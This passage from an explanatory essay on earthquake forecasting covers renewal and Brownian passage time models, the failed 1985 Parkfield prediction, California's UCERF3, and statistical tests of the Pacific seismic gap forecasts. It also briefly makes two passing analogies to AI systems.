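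The models diverge most for a long-overdue fault, where there is almost no evidence to choose between them. Under the Brownian model in the table, only one interval in about 19,000 would last 100 years. Even for repeating earthquakes, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) note that researchers cannot easily tell the candidate distributions apart, and can reject only the exponential for most of those sequences.

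### The conditional probability and its inputs

Let $F(t)=1-S(t)$ be the probability that the next event comes within $t$ years of the last. If $t$ years have already passed quietly, the chance of an event in the next $\Delta$ years is

$$\frac{F(t+\Delta)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}.$$

This gives the same answer as the earlier formula based on the hazard. For the Brownian model, $F$ can be written with the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$, so a spreadsheet is enough:

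$$F(t)=\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{t/\mu}-\sqrt{\mu/t}}{\alpha}\right)+e^{2/\alpha^2}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{t/\mu}+\sqrt{\mu/t}}{\alpha}\right).$$

The forecaster has to supply the mean interval, the aperiodicity and the date of the last event.

With five intervals and a true aperiodicity of 0.5, the estimated mean has a standard error of 22%. The time since the last event also affects the estimate if it is already longer than the average interval. On the Brigham City segment of the Wasatch fault in Utah, the last large earthquake was around 130 BC. An earlier estimate used only the completed intervals and gave a mean of 1,282 years and an aperiodicity of 0.11. When Ellsworth and colleagues included the unfinished interval, they got 1,476 years and 0.31.

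Aperiodicity is harder to estimate than the mean. Parkfield's five intervals up to 1966 have an aperiodicity of 0.33, but if such intervals are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The process could therefore be fairly regular or close to memoryless. Estimates from short records also tend to be too low, which makes faults look more regular than they are. Ellsworth and colleagues therefore pooled 37 sequences, from tiny repeating earthquakes to one of magnitude 9.2. The estimates averaged 0.44, and simulations with a true value of 0.5 produced a similar spread, so they proposed 0.5 as a provisional value for all faults. This is a reasonable default, but using it assumes that a fault resembles those in the 37 sequences, most of which are on the San Andreas system.

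The date of a fault's last earthquake may be exact if people recorded it. Otherwise researchers estimate it from disturbed layers in trenches, and in the Bay region the range of possible dates was between 63 and 666 years wide, depending on the segment. Later evidence can also change a date by centuries. California's official forecasts dated the last large earthquake on the eastern Garlock fault to the year 1000 in one edition and to 1490 in the next.

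### The Parkfield prediction

Parkfield had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The intervals average 21.8 years by calendar year, or 21.9 by exact date. The first three lasted 24, 20 and 21 years. The last two lasted 12 and 32 years, for a total of 44, or about twice the average interval.

Bakun and Lindh took this as a sign that the 1934 earthquake was an early failure in an otherwise regular series. In their model, every earthquake releases the same amount of stress. An early one starts from a lower stress and leaves the fault further below its threshold than usual, so the next interval is longer and the series returns to its timetable. This is not a renewal process, because the length of each interval depends on the one before it. Something could trigger an earthquake early, and they suggested that a foreshock had done so in 1934. An earthquake could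 not be late, because the fault had to fail once stress reached the threshold.

To get a date, they numbered the earthquakes from one to six and fitted a straight line to the dates, leaving out 1934 but keeping its number. The line puts the seventh earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years either way. This was the basis for the prediction of a 95% chance of a Parkfield earthquake before 1993. Including the 1934 date moves the estimate to 1983 and widens the interval to almost 17 years either way, so the prediction's precision came from leaving that date out.

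The table compares the prediction with renewal and memoryless forecasts made from the same records. All use a mean of 21.9 years and take as given that no earthquake had occurred by the start of 1985.

| Model | Chance of an earthquake in 1985–1992 | Chance of waiting until late September 2004 or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 31% | 41% |
| Brownian passage time, aperiodicity 0.5 | 51% | 15% |
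| Brownian passage time, aperiodicity 0.33 | 64% | 5% |
| Bakun and Lindh's regression | 95% | about 0.1% |

So a renewal model gave good reason to expect an earthquake sooner than a memoryless model did, but it didn't justify close to 95% confidence. In a note to their paper, Bakun and Lindh gave two lower estimates, 31% from a memoryless model and 67% from another analysis of long-term probabilities. They also warned that the 95% interval had very limited significance with so few data. Even so, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, theirs was the first earthquake prediction ever approved by the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), which advised the federal government.

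The earthquake had not happened by the end of 1992. In NEPEC's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, 1993 and Beyond* (1993), a working group concluded that the model was too simple. Surveys had shown that the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes moved the ground by measurably different amounts, contrary to the model's assumption of identical releases. The group also thought that the original calculation should have included the probability that the model was wrong. For example, equal weights on the regression and the memoryless model would have given a probability of $(95\%+31\%)/2$, or 63%, that the earthquake would happen by the end of 1992. The absence of an earthquake would then have reduced the weight on the regression from 50% to 7%, because the regression gave that outcome a 5% chance and the memoryless model gave it 69%.

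Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, objected to both the window and the omission of 1934. Everyone knew in 1985 that the earthquake had not yet happened, so only the late side of the interval mattered, and a one-sided 95% limit would have expired in October 1991. Savage also argued that an earthquake in the near future would not vindicate the prediction, because simpler explanations that kept the 1934 date would account for it better.

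The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on September 28, 2004, after a gap of 38 years. The 1985 prediction had plainly failed on timing, but the date was much weaker evidence against renewal models in general. One earthquake was not enough to distinguish the memoryless model from the Brownian ones, because the probability density for that date under the memoryless model was only about 1.2 times the density under the Brownian model with an aperiodicity of 0.5, and about twice the density under the one with 0.33.

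Whether the 2004 earthquake otherwise matched the prediction depends on which features count. It broke the expected section of the fault and was about the expected size. But CISN, a Californian earthquake-monitoring network, notes that the rupture began at the southeast end and ran northwest, the reverse of 1922, 1934 and 1966. The earthquake also had no foreshock, whereas a magnitude-5 foreshock had come 17 minutes before each of the previous two. Bakun and Lindh had defined characteristic earthquakes as ones that repeat with the same magnitude, location and rupture length, and in some cases the same starting point and direction. They had also allowed that the next one might break through to the southeast and grow to between magnitude 6.5 and 7. Such an earthquake would have been far larger than the magnitude 5.5 to 6 in the prediction NEPEC approved, and it is unclear whether it would have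 counted as a success.

Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the prediction was too vague in several respects, and that an earthquake fitting its general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. They also suspect that the record looks regular partly because of how its earthquakes were selected. The NEPEC group had reported that researchers studying the years before 1930 found ten previously unrecognised earthquakes above magnitude 5.5 within 100 km of Parkfield, and had questioned whether all the early events in the series broke the same patch of the fault. If the analyst chooses which earthquakes belong to the series after seeing their dates, an aperiodicity of 0.33 is not good evidence that they recur at regular intervals.

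Defenders put more weight on the place than the date. The NEPEC group still considered Parkfield the most likely location in the United States for recording a moderate earthquake with instruments, and estimated the chance at about 10% a year. That forecast was easier to reconcile with what followed, since at that rate there is a 29% chance of waiting almost twelve more years. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, call the 2004 event the best-recorded earthquake up to that time, thanks to instruments installed there because of the prediction. They accept that simple recurrence models failed. In one version, a fault is ready again once it has regained the slip released in its last earthquake, and Parkfield had done so long before 2004. In another, a longer wait produces a larger earthquake, but the one in 2004 was no larger than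 usual. In *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005), Bakun himself and his coauthors recommended working on better predictions of where damaging shaking will occur and how strong it will be.

The defenders' case for the location is persuasive, but it adds little support for accumulating hazard, because a memoryless model with a high local rate would also have identified Parkfield.

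Adding the 38-year interval raised the mean time between earthquakes to 24.6 years and the aperiodicity to 0.38. In *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield*, González, Gómez and Pacheco fitted five renewal models to the longer series. If the fault stays quiet until around 2030, the models give an 8.5% to 10% annual chance of an earthquake. If it stays quiet for 37 years, the annual chance is 12% to 17%.

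### California's official forecast

Parkfield is unusually simple because its earthquakes seem to break roughly the same stretch of fault each time. Elsewhere, a large earthquake may break parts of several faults with different histories. California's official attempt to handle this is the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, or UCERF3. In *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities*, Field, Biasi and colleagues explain how its time-dependent version, which appeared in 2015, works.

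UCERF3 divides California's faults into about 2,600 subsections and includes more than 250,000 possible ruptures, each of which breaks two or more neighbouring subsections. For each rupture, it averages the mean intervals between earthquakes on the subsections involved, weighted by area. It also averages the time since each subsection's last earthquake, expressed as a fraction of that subsection's mean interval. From these two averages, the Brownian passage time formula gives the chance of a rupture on that stretch, assuming this rupture is the next to occur there. The forecast then multiplies that chance by the share of earthquakes on the stretch that take this form.

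Suppose a rupture would break two subsections of equal area. One has a mean interval of 100 years and last broke 80 years ago. The other has a mean interval of 200 years and last broke 60 years ago. The average interval is 150 years, and the average elapsed fraction is $(0.8+0.3)/2$, or 0.55. With an aperiodicity of 0.5, the chance of an event in the next 30 years is 24%. If this particular rupture happens once every 600 years on average, its share of that chance is 150/600, which gives 6.1%. Its long-run rate alone would give 4.9%.

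The previous official forecast averaged the subsections' probabilities instead. In simulations, that method produced earthquakes more often than its starting rates implied, and the excess would have been about 20% with UCERF3's many overlapping ruptures. The new method still produces about 10% too many, which Field and colleagues accept because other uncertainties are much larger.

Most Californian faults have no known date for their last large earthquake. The forecast assumes only that it happened before 1875, a compromise between experts who preferred dates from about 1850 to 1900. If $H$ is the number of years without an event since then, the chance of an event in the next $\Delta$ years is

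$$\frac{\int_H^{H+\Delta}S(u)\,du}{\int_H^\infty S(u)\,du}.$$

This formula averages the conditional probability over every elapsed time longer than $H$, weighting each by how common it would be in a long series of earthquakes. In 2014, $H$ was 139 years. For a fault with a mean interval of 200 years and an aperiodicity of 0.5, the formula gives a 26% chance over the following 30 years, compared with 14% for a memoryless model. With a mean interval of 2,000 years, the two figures are 1.6% and 1.5%, so knowing that a fault has not ruptured for 139 years changes the forecast substantially only if its mean interval is a few centuries.

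Field and colleagues used three sets of aperiodicities and a memoryless option:

| Option | Magnitude up to 6.7 | 6.7 to 7.2 | 7.2 to 7.7 | Above 7.7 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40% |
| High | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Poisson | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Larger earthquakes get lower values because they presumably reset the stress on a fault more completely, and because computer simulations of faults show the same pattern. These values apply to whole ruptures. At a single point on a fault, where overlapping ruptures add short intervals between earthquakes, the three sets correspond to roughly 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

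The weights came from an informal poll at a review meeting in January 2014. The Poisson model kept 20% partly because some participants thought elastic rebound was still unverified. The 20% also served as a hedge against an awkward implication of the renewal models, that a large earthquake cannot be followed immediately by a smaller but still sizeable one within the same rupture area. Field and colleagues concede that using the weight as a hedge is not technically correct, since the options are supposed to be competing descriptions of nature.

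There are 1,440 versions of the long-run earthquake rates, built from different assumptions about fault geometry, slip rates and other factors. Combining each with the four options above gives 5,760 forecasts. For the southern San Andreas, the weighted average chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the 30 years from 2014 is 53%, but individual forecasts range from 17% to 93%. Field and colleagues decline to call such ranges confidence intervals because they know their set of assumptions is incomplete.

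For most faults, getting the average rate right matters more than deciding whether the hazard accumulates. Adding memory to a memoryless forecast multiplies the average probability for the southern San Andreas by 1.45 and barely changes it for the northern San Andreas. Across all fault sections, the factor ranges from 0.22, on one that ruptured in 1992, to 1.97. The 30-year chance for the San Jacinto fault fell from 32% in the previous forecast to 9%, and the chance for the Calaveras fault rose from 8% to 25%, both mostly because of revised long-run rates.

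The forecast assumes that hazard accumulates. Field and colleagues write that data have been too limited to confirm elastic rebound definitively, at least for large, damaging earthquakes. They describe their probabilities as a best estimate of its effect, assuming it exists and can be separated from other influences, such as earthquake clustering, which they leave out. The Pacific Rim forecasts could be tested faster because they covered many faults at once.

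## What happened when seismic gap forecasts were tested

Both Pacific Rim forecasts applied the seismic gap hypothesis, which holds that the stretches of a plate boundary that have gone longest without a large earthquake are the most likely places for the next one. Seismologists could score the published forecasts against later earthquakes.

### The two forecasts

McCann and colleagues counted a stretch of plate boundary as a gap if it had gone more than 30 years without a large earthquake. Their 1979 map sorted 125 zones into six coloured categories, three of which depended on the time since the last large earthquake. The 17 red zones had the highest potential for another, the 34 orange zones came next, and the 36 green zones had the lowest. The map relied on other geological evidence for the remaining 38 zones, where the historical record was incomplete or contained no great earthquake,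 or where the plates moved almost parallel to the boundary. The forecast covered the next few decades and ranked the zones without giving probabilities.

Nishenko (1991), in *Circum-Pacific seismic potential*, gave each zone a characteristic magnitude and the probability of an earthquake of that size within 5, 10 and 20 years of the start of 1989. Nishenko's nearly identical 1989 report, *Circum-Pacific Seismic Potential 1989-1999*, explains the method. Nishenko estimated the typical interval between such earthquakes in each zone from historical records, from geological dating of earlier earthquakes, or by dividing the slip in the last earthquake by the rate of plate motion. Nishenko then used a lognormal distribution with the same relative spread, 0.215, for every zone, and widened it where the typical interval was uncertain.

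A spread of 0.215 puts about two thirds of intervals between 19% below the median and 24% above it. Those intervals are far more regular than with the aperiodicity of 0.5 that Ellsworth and colleagues later proposed. Suppose a zone has a mean interval of 20 years and has been quiet for 20. The chance of an earthquake in the next ten years is 95% with Nishenko's spread (before any widening), 66% with a lognormal whose aperiodicity is 0.5, and 39% with a memoryless model.

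### Were the gaps more dangerous?

Kagan and Jackson tested the ranking in 1991 using ten years of data, with more than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above. They rejected the hypothesis that a long quiet period raises the potential for an earthquake. Rong and colleagues repeated the test with about twenty years of data, from June 1978 to the end of 1998. They counted a zone as filled if it had at least one qualifying earthquake. The table averages their results over three ways of measuring magnitude.

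| Category | Zones | Share filled, magnitude 7 or above | Earthquakes per zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (highest potential) | 17 | 28% | 0.39 |
| Orange | 34 | 52% | 1.15 |
| Green (lowest potential) | 36 | 44% | 1.13 |

Earthquakes filled only four or five of the 17 red zones, depending on the magnitude measure, against about 48% of the orange and green ones. McCann and colleagues had not said how much more dangerous a red zone should be, so Rong and colleagues had to assume a ratio. If a red zone were 1.5 times as likely to fill, its probability would be 0.72, and the chance of five or fewer filled red zones would be

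$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{17}{i}\,0.72^{\,i}\,0.28^{\,17-i}\approx 3.2\times10^{-4}.$$

The chance of the observed record would be about 10% if there were no difference between the colours, 4.5% if red zones had a 10% advantage, and about $9\times10^{-14}$ if a red zone were twice as likely to fill. The record therefore rules out the large differences that would have made the map useful, though perhaps not a very small one.

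The evidence that the gaps were actually *safer* is weaker. Rong and colleagues compared the shares of filled zones using a ratio $\lambda$, which is the likelihood of the data if both colours have the same probability of filling, divided by the likelihood if each colour has its own. For large samples, $-2\log\lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The ratio was 0.24 for red against orange and 0.53 for red against green. Neither value is low enough to reject equality at the usual 95% standard.

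Counting every earthquake, instead of only the first in each zone, changed the result. The red zones then had a significantly lower earthquake rate than zones of either other colour, at a confidence level of 99.6%. However, that calculation assumes earthquakes are independent, so it overstates the confidence if they cluster. In one catalogue, a single orange zone in the Philippines had 12 of the 40 earthquakes in orange zones, including two pairs that each struck on a single day. The difference was also not significant at magnitude 7.5 and above.

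Nishenko and Sykes (1993), who supported the gap hypothesis, objected to the ten-year test in *Comment on "Seismic gap hypothesis"*, and Jackson and Kagan (1993) answered them in *Reply*. According to Rong and colleagues, the dispute was mostly about how to read the 1979 forecast and which earthquakes should count. Nishenko and Sykes held that the forecast was for magnitude 7.5 and above. Rong and colleagues point out that the 1979 paper clearly stated magnitude 7, but they also ran the test at 7.5. Earthquakes of that size filled no more than two red zones. The probability of so few would be 2% if red zones were 1.5 times as likely to fill as the others, and 0.1% if they were twice as likely.

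A better objection is that the colours compare zones with different long-run earthquake rates. The zones that have gone longest without an earthquake tend to be the ones with low rates, just as AI systems with clean records tend to be the reliable ones. So the red zones could be less active than the green ones even if the hazard in every zone rose with quiet time. The 1979 test is therefore strong evidence against using a long quiet period to pick out the most dangerous places, but weaker evidence about how hazard changes on any one fault. Nishenko's forecast largely avoids this problem because it gave each zone its own typical interval.

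### Three tests of the 1991 probabilities

In *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1995) scored the first five years of Nishenko's forecast. The probabilities added up to 9.2 filled zones, but only two filled. Rong and colleagues then scored the full decade from 1989 to 1998, using 98 zones. Where Nishenko had given two characteristic magnitudes for a zone, they used the smaller, which made a success easier. They counted probabilities listed as "less than 1%" as 0.5%.

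For comparison, they made a memoryless forecast by estimating a constant rate for each zone from a smoothed map of earthquakes between 1977 and 1988. They extended this rate to the characteristic magnitude with the Gutenberg-Richter relation, under which earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Neither forecast used earthquakes after 1988.

Let $p_i$ be a model's probability that zone $i$ would fill, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the zone filled and 0 if it did not. The number test compares the number of filled zones, $N=\sum c_i$, with the model's expected number, $\sum p_i$. To see how much $N$ should vary by chance, Rong and colleagues simulated 100,000 decades for each model. In each simulated decade, they drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the 98 zones and marked the zone as filled if the number was below $p_i$. A model fails if the actual $N$ lies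 in the lowest or highest 2.5% of its simulated values.

Nishenko's probabilities add up to 17.5 filled zones and the Poisson model's to 3.3. The actual number was five. Under the gap model, $N$ has a standard deviation of about 3.1, so five is four standard deviations too low. The shortfall is easy to see among the ten zones that Nishenko rated above 50%. About 6.5 of them should have filled, but only one did in the US government's earthquake catalogue and two in the catalogue kept at Harvard. (Both catalogues give a total of five, but they agree on only two of the zones, because they measure magnitudes and locations differently.)

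The likelihood test also takes account of which zones filled. It uses the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the exact record:

$$L=\sum_i\left[c_i\log p_i+(1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\right].$$

A filled zone lowers a model's score slightly if the model gave it a 60% chance of filling ($\log 0.6 \approx -0.5$) and much more if the model gave it a 0.5% chance ($\log 0.005 \approx -5.3$). The test then compares the score for the actual record with the scores for records simulated from the model. The model fails if the actual score falls in the lowest 5%.

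On its own, the likelihood test can pass a forecast that expects far too many earthquakes. If 100 zones each have a 10% chance of filling, the expected number filled is ten, and the chance that none fills is about 1 in 38,000. Yet a record with no filled zones scores $-10.5$, while a record with any particular ten filled scores $-32.5$. Whenever the probabilities are below one half, an empty zone scores better than a filled one, so a decade with far fewer earthquakes than expected scores very well. This is why Nishenko's forecast passed the likelihood test at the characteristic magnitudes, even though less than a third of the expected number of earthquakes occurred. Rong and colleagues therefore insist on running the number test as well.

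The likelihood-ratio test compares the two models directly. With $p_i$ for the gap model and $q_i$ for the Poisson model, the score is

$$R=\sum_i\left[c_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}+(1-c_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i}\right].$$

A positive score favours the gap model. The scores were $-16$ with the US catalogue and $-11$ with Harvard's, so the record was millions of times more probable under the Poisson model with the US catalogue and tens of thousands of times more probable with Harvard's. Fewer than 1% of the decades simulated from the gap model scored that low.

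The next table gives the share of each model's simulated decades that scored below the actual decade. The first figure in each pair is for the US catalogue and the second is for Harvard's. The lower threshold includes earthquakes up to half a magnitude unit below the characteristic magnitude, because the characteristic magnitudes were uncertain.

| Test | Threshold | Gap model | Poisson model |
|---|---|---|---|
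| Number | Characteristic | 0%, 0% (fails) | 79%, 79% |
| Likelihood | Characteristic | 16%, 50% | 7%, 6% |
| Ratio | Characteristic | 0%, 0% (fails) | 80%, 97% |
| Number | Half a unit lower | 12%, 8% | 80%, 71% |
| Likelihood | Half a unit lower | 0%, 0% (fails) | 3%, 0.3% (fails) |
| Ratio | Half a unit lower | 0%, 0% (fails) | 61%, 96% |

The gap model passed the number test only after the threshold was lowered, which let 13 earthquakes qualify in one catalogue and 12 in the other. But several of these earthquakes struck zones that Nishenko had given a probability below 1%, and the model failed the other two tests.

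The Poisson model failed the likelihood test at the lower threshold and came close to failing it at the higher one. It had the total about right but gave low probabilities to some of the zones that filled, which is not surprising for a map based on only twelve years of earthquakes. According to *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008), Kagan and Jackson designed their approach so that both hypotheses could fail, whereas a standard test has to favour one or the other. The Poisson model won the comparison but did not adequately describe Pacific earthquakes, and Rong and colleagues say that its validity "should not be taken as proven".

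In the table, the actual decade in the Harvard catalogue has a higher ratio score than 97% of the decades simulated from the Poisson model. A high score favours the gap model, so the actual earthquakes were more concentrated in Nishenko's high-probability zones than they usually would be under the Poisson model. Three of the five filled zones in that catalogue had ratings of 47% or more. Rong and colleagues instead took the 97% figure as a sign that the Poisson forecast had done unusually well.

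Scaling both models' probabilities to add up to five, the number of earthquakes that occurred, separates errors in the forecast total from errors in the ordering of the zones. This removes almost all of the gap model's deficit with the Harvard catalogue and cuts it from 16 to about 5 with the US one. The scaling uses hindsight, and five earthquakes are a small sample, but the result suggests that the gap model failed mostly by forecasting too many earthquakes. After this correction, using elapsed time and typical intervals identified the zones no better than a smoothed map of recent earthquakes did, and it did worse with the US catalogue.

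### Why the forecast called for too many earthquakes

Kagan and Jackson trace the excess to the way Nishenko estimated intervals. Some zones were included in the forecast because they had had two or more large earthquakes in the previous few centuries. A zone that happened to have two close together was more likely to qualify than an equally active zone that happened to have one.

The estimates also left out the quiet time before the first known earthquake and after the last. Suppose the record for a zone covers 180 years and contains two large earthquakes 50 years apart. The only completed interval suggests an average of 50 years between earthquakes, but two earthquakes in 180 years is a rate of one every 90 years. The same omission made the early estimate of the average interval for the Wasatch fault too short.

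Slip outside the forecast earthquakes was another problem. If a plate moves 8 cm a year and the last earthquake released 4 m, dividing the slip by the rate gives an interval of 50 years. If a quarter of the motion instead happens in smaller or larger earthquakes, or as slow slip with no earthquake, the interval is 67 years. Nishenko noted in 1989 that such direct estimates assumed no slow slip and so gave the maximum probability.

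The characteristic magnitudes may have been wrong too. Rong and colleagues cite Kagan's finding that earthquakes in the forecast zones had the same distribution of sizes as earthquakes elsewhere. They conclude that either there is no characteristic size, or Nishenko set it much too low, which made the intervals too short. Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884*, give the 2004 Sumatra and 2011 Tohoku earthquakes as examples, since both broke through several supposed boundaries between segments. They also credit Nishenko with stating the gap model in a form that could be proved wrong, because a decisive test usually needs 15 to 20 relevant events and most modern versions cover regions too small to produce that many within a few years.

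These flaws mostly concern the long-run rate. Nishenko's estimates, rather than the idea that hazard accumulates, could therefore be to blame for the error in the total number of earthquakes. But that would not explain why so many of the earthquakes at the lower threshold occurred in zones rated nearly safe.

### A similar forecast for Mexico

In 1987 Nishenko and Krishna Singh published earthquake probabilities for 11 segments of the plate boundary off Mexico. *A Test of the Earthquake Gap Hypothesis in Mexico* (Husker, Werner and Santoyo, 2021) compared these with the earthquakes of the following 20 years. The forecast implied that six of the 11 segments would have an earthquake of magnitude 7.4 or above, and only one did. Simulated catalogues based on the forecast matched the outcome in 48% of segments, compared with 73% for catalogues with the average number of earthquakes placed at random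 along the coast.

Those percentages exaggerate the skill of both models. Only one of the 11 segments had an earthquake, so a forecast of no earthquakes anywhere would have been right for 91% of them. The later journal version, *A Test of the Earthquake Gap Hypothesis in Mexico* (2023), reports that none of the four segments given a probability of 70% or more had an earthquake. If the segments are independent, the forecast gave that outcome a chance of less than 1%. A magnitude 8.0 earthquake struck a segment that had been given a probability below 16%.

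The Mexican result is not fully independent of the Pacific one, since Nishenko's 1991 forecast also included Mexican zones and the periods overlap. The 2023 analysis found that Nishenko and Singh had used an imprecise definition of a characteristic earthquake when choosing the past earthquakes behind their forecast, and that even so the intervals between them varied widely. This suggests that the narrow spread of 0.215 was a mistake, as well as the long-run rates.

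### Earthquake sizes in today's hazard models

The gap forecasts combined a claim about timing with the claim that a fault produces more large earthquakes than the number of its small ones would suggest. Official hazard models still include the second claim, about size. *Testing characteristic magnitude distributions in modern PSHA models* (Page, Milner and Field, 2026) tested it against 93 years of earthquakes in the western United States. (PSHA is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, the standard method behind building codes and insurance rates.) The test used the 2023 national hazard model, in which this surplus of large earthquakes appears in some regions, partly because of how the model combines recent earthquake counts with long-term geological evidence.

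In those regions the model implied more large earthquakes than occurred in the 93 years, and the difference was outside the model's confidence bounds. Page and colleagues also found discrepancies in UCERF3, the Californian forecast that Field had led, and no significant difference between the size distributions of earthquakes near faults and away from them. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026), a review of the field, describes the characteristic earthquake model as an oversimplification and notes that most catalogues lack the expected surplus of earthquakes at a characteristic size.

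These results don't show whether hazard accumulates, because a fault could have earthquakes of one size at random times, or earthquakes of every size with the largest coming at regular intervals. The comparison is also retrospective, because the 93 years came before the model. In an earlier version of the work, *Testing Magnitude Distributions Near Faults in Modern PSHA Models*, Page and Milner (2025) suggested that earthquake rates near faults may change greatly over time, in which case a quiet 93 years could be misleading about the long run. The result does affect the average rate in a forecast. If a model has too many large earthquakes, its probabilities will be too high whether or not it also assumes that hazard accumulates.

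### From accumulating strain to accumulating hazard

The tests did not refute elastic rebound. *Characteristic earthquakes and seismic gaps* (Jackson and Kagan, 2011) still accepts it but rejects the simple gap theory because large earthquakes happen outside gaps as well as in them.

Inferring a rising hazard from stored strain requires several further assumptions. A large earthquake has to release most of the strain on its stretch of fault, and about the same share each time. The fault has to fail at roughly the same stress in every cycle. Between large earthquakes, neighbouring earthquakes must not add or remove much stress, and slow slip and earthquakes of other sizes must accommodate little of the plate motion. If any of these assumptions is wrong enough, the time since the last earthquake is a poor guide to how close the next one is.

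The first assumption failed recently in Kamchatka, in the far east of Russia. A magnitude-9 earthquake struck there in 1952 and another of nearly that size in 2025. *Breaking the Cycle*, an analysis of the 2025 event, found slip of more than 9 m over a broad area that matched the area of large slip in 1952. The plates had moved only about 6 m between the two earthquakes. At that rate, 9 m of slip would take about 110 years to build up, but the second earthquake came after 73. The 1952 earthquake probably left a good deal of strain unreleased. Fukahata, Yagi and colleagues conclude more generally, in *The 2025 Kamchatka Earthquake Exhumed Problems of the Time-predictable Model*, that the strain remaining just after a large earthquake differs from one cycle to the next.

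So an observer who knew the exact plate speed and time of the last earthquake would still not know how much strain the fault had stored. Anyone who sees growing compute as pressure building toward an AI event would face the same problem.

The best evidence for the gap hypothesis comes from the histories of particular places. *Earthquake recurrence and risk assessment* (1989) surveyed well-documented stretches of the Pacific boundary that had broken more than once, and found that earthquakes were concentrated late in the cycle and that sequences of them filled gaps in a remarkably orderly way. Nishenko also cited a successful forecast of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake at Valparaíso, Chile, in 1985, where large earthquakes had occurred in 1822 and 1906. These regularities are real, and they may mean that some faults behave as the hypothesis says. But both examples start from places with a clear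 history of repetition, and a map of successful forecasts, such as the one in Nishenko's report, leaves out the forecasts that failed, whereas the Pacific-wide tests counted every zone.

### False reassurance after an event

In a renewal model with accumulating hazard, an event is least likely just after the previous one. For earthquakes, this is the prediction that would do the most harm if wrong, and the evidence against it is fairly direct.

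Kagan and Jackson (1999), in *Worldwide Doublets of Large Shallow Earthquakes*, examined every pair of shallow earthquakes in the Harvard catalogue with magnitudes of 7.5 or above and centres less than 100 km apart. Earthquakes this large usually break areas more than 100 km across, so the two ruptures in a pair probably overlapped. In every pair, the second earthquake came well before plate motion could have restored the strain released by the first. Rong and colleagues add that the intervals between such earthquakes were most often close to zero. Jiang, Stein and Trugman (2026), in *The Duality of Doublets*, concluded that the abundance of pairs raises the hazard after a large earthquake.

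Nishenko's forecast is an example of this mistake. It gave 31 of the 98 zones less than a 1% chance each of being filled during the decade, and the expected number filled among them was about 0.15. At the characteristic magnitudes, one was filled in each catalogue, which could be bad luck. At the lower threshold, three were filled in one catalogue and four in the other. Even if lowering the threshold tripled the expected number to 0.45, the chance of three or more would be only about 1%. Two of the earthquakes, both around magnitude 8, struck zones in the Kuril Islands 14 months apart, in October 1994 and December 1995.

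A supporter of renewal models can answer that the second earthquake in a pair often breaks a different patch of the fault, so the first patch is safer for a while. Rong and colleagues accept that whether such pairs count as the same fault breaking again is debatable, but the distinction hardly matters to people living nearby. Kagan and colleagues argue that the gap model wrongly implies that the danger to them has passed.

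## Where large earthquakes recur regularly and where they cluster

The failed Pacific forecasts covered about a hundred zones, most with only a few known earthquakes each. Some individual faults have much better records, and on a few of these the timing of earthquakes looks distinctly regular. These faults are the best evidence that hazard can accumulate.

### The Alpine Fault

New Zealand's Alpine Fault runs for about 600 km along the South Island and produces earthquakes of about magnitude 8. At Hokuri Creek, near its southern end, fault movements repeatedly dammed the stream and buried peat under silt. *Major Earthquakes Occur Regularly on an Isolated Plate Boundary Fault* (Berryman, Cochran and colleagues, 2012) dates these layers and identifies 24 ruptures in 8,000 years, with an aperiodicity of 0.33. *8000-year quake record improves understanding of Alpine Fault* (GNS Science, 2012)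 gives a mean interval of 330 years, with individual intervals ranging from about 140 to 510 years.

A memoryless fault would be very unlikely to leave such a record. With a mean of 330 years, the chance that none of 23 intervals is shorter than 140 years is $e^{-23\times140/330}$, or about 1 in 17,000. The creek's record may lack some short intervals, since a second earthquake could come before new peat had formed. But even if geologists could not separate earthquakes less than 50 years apart, the chance would rise only to about 1 in 1,600.

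In 2012, GNS Science used these results to forecast a 30% chance of a large earthquake in the next 50 years. The last one was in 1717, 295 years earlier. The Brownian passage time model gives 33% with these figures, and a memoryless model gives 14%. GNS Science stressed that this was not a prediction and that the earthquake could be up to 100 years away. The results are strong evidence about past earthquakes, but they are not a prospective test. The forecast window runs until 2062, and one fault is unlikely to provide more than one outcome by then.

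The length of the earthquake record greatly affected the forecast. Earlier estimates relied on three or four earthquakes. One such estimate, described in Western Washington University's *Geologists find fault in optimism on alpine quake risk*, put the mean interval near Haast at 480 years. With that mean and the same aperiodicity, the chance of a large earthquake within 50 years would be 12% instead of 33%.

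Some evidence suggests less regularity. According to ENN's *Seismic activity of New Zealand's Alpine Fault more complex than suspected*, part of the fault probably had a smaller earthquake in the 19th century, between the great ruptures, so the regularity may apply only to the largest events. Ghazoui and colleagues find that intervals between earthquakes in long lake and marine records, including one from New Zealand, fit the exponential distribution of a memoryless process. This may be compatible with regular recurrence on a single fault, because a lake bed can record shaking from several faults, and merging several regular series that are out of step produces a nearly memoryless one.

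### Five-year cycles on the ocean floor

The Gofar fault, about 1,600 km off Ecuador, goes through many more earthquake cycles per century. Two plates slide past each other there at 14 cm a year, and the same patches of the fault break in earthquakes of about magnitude 6 every five or six years.

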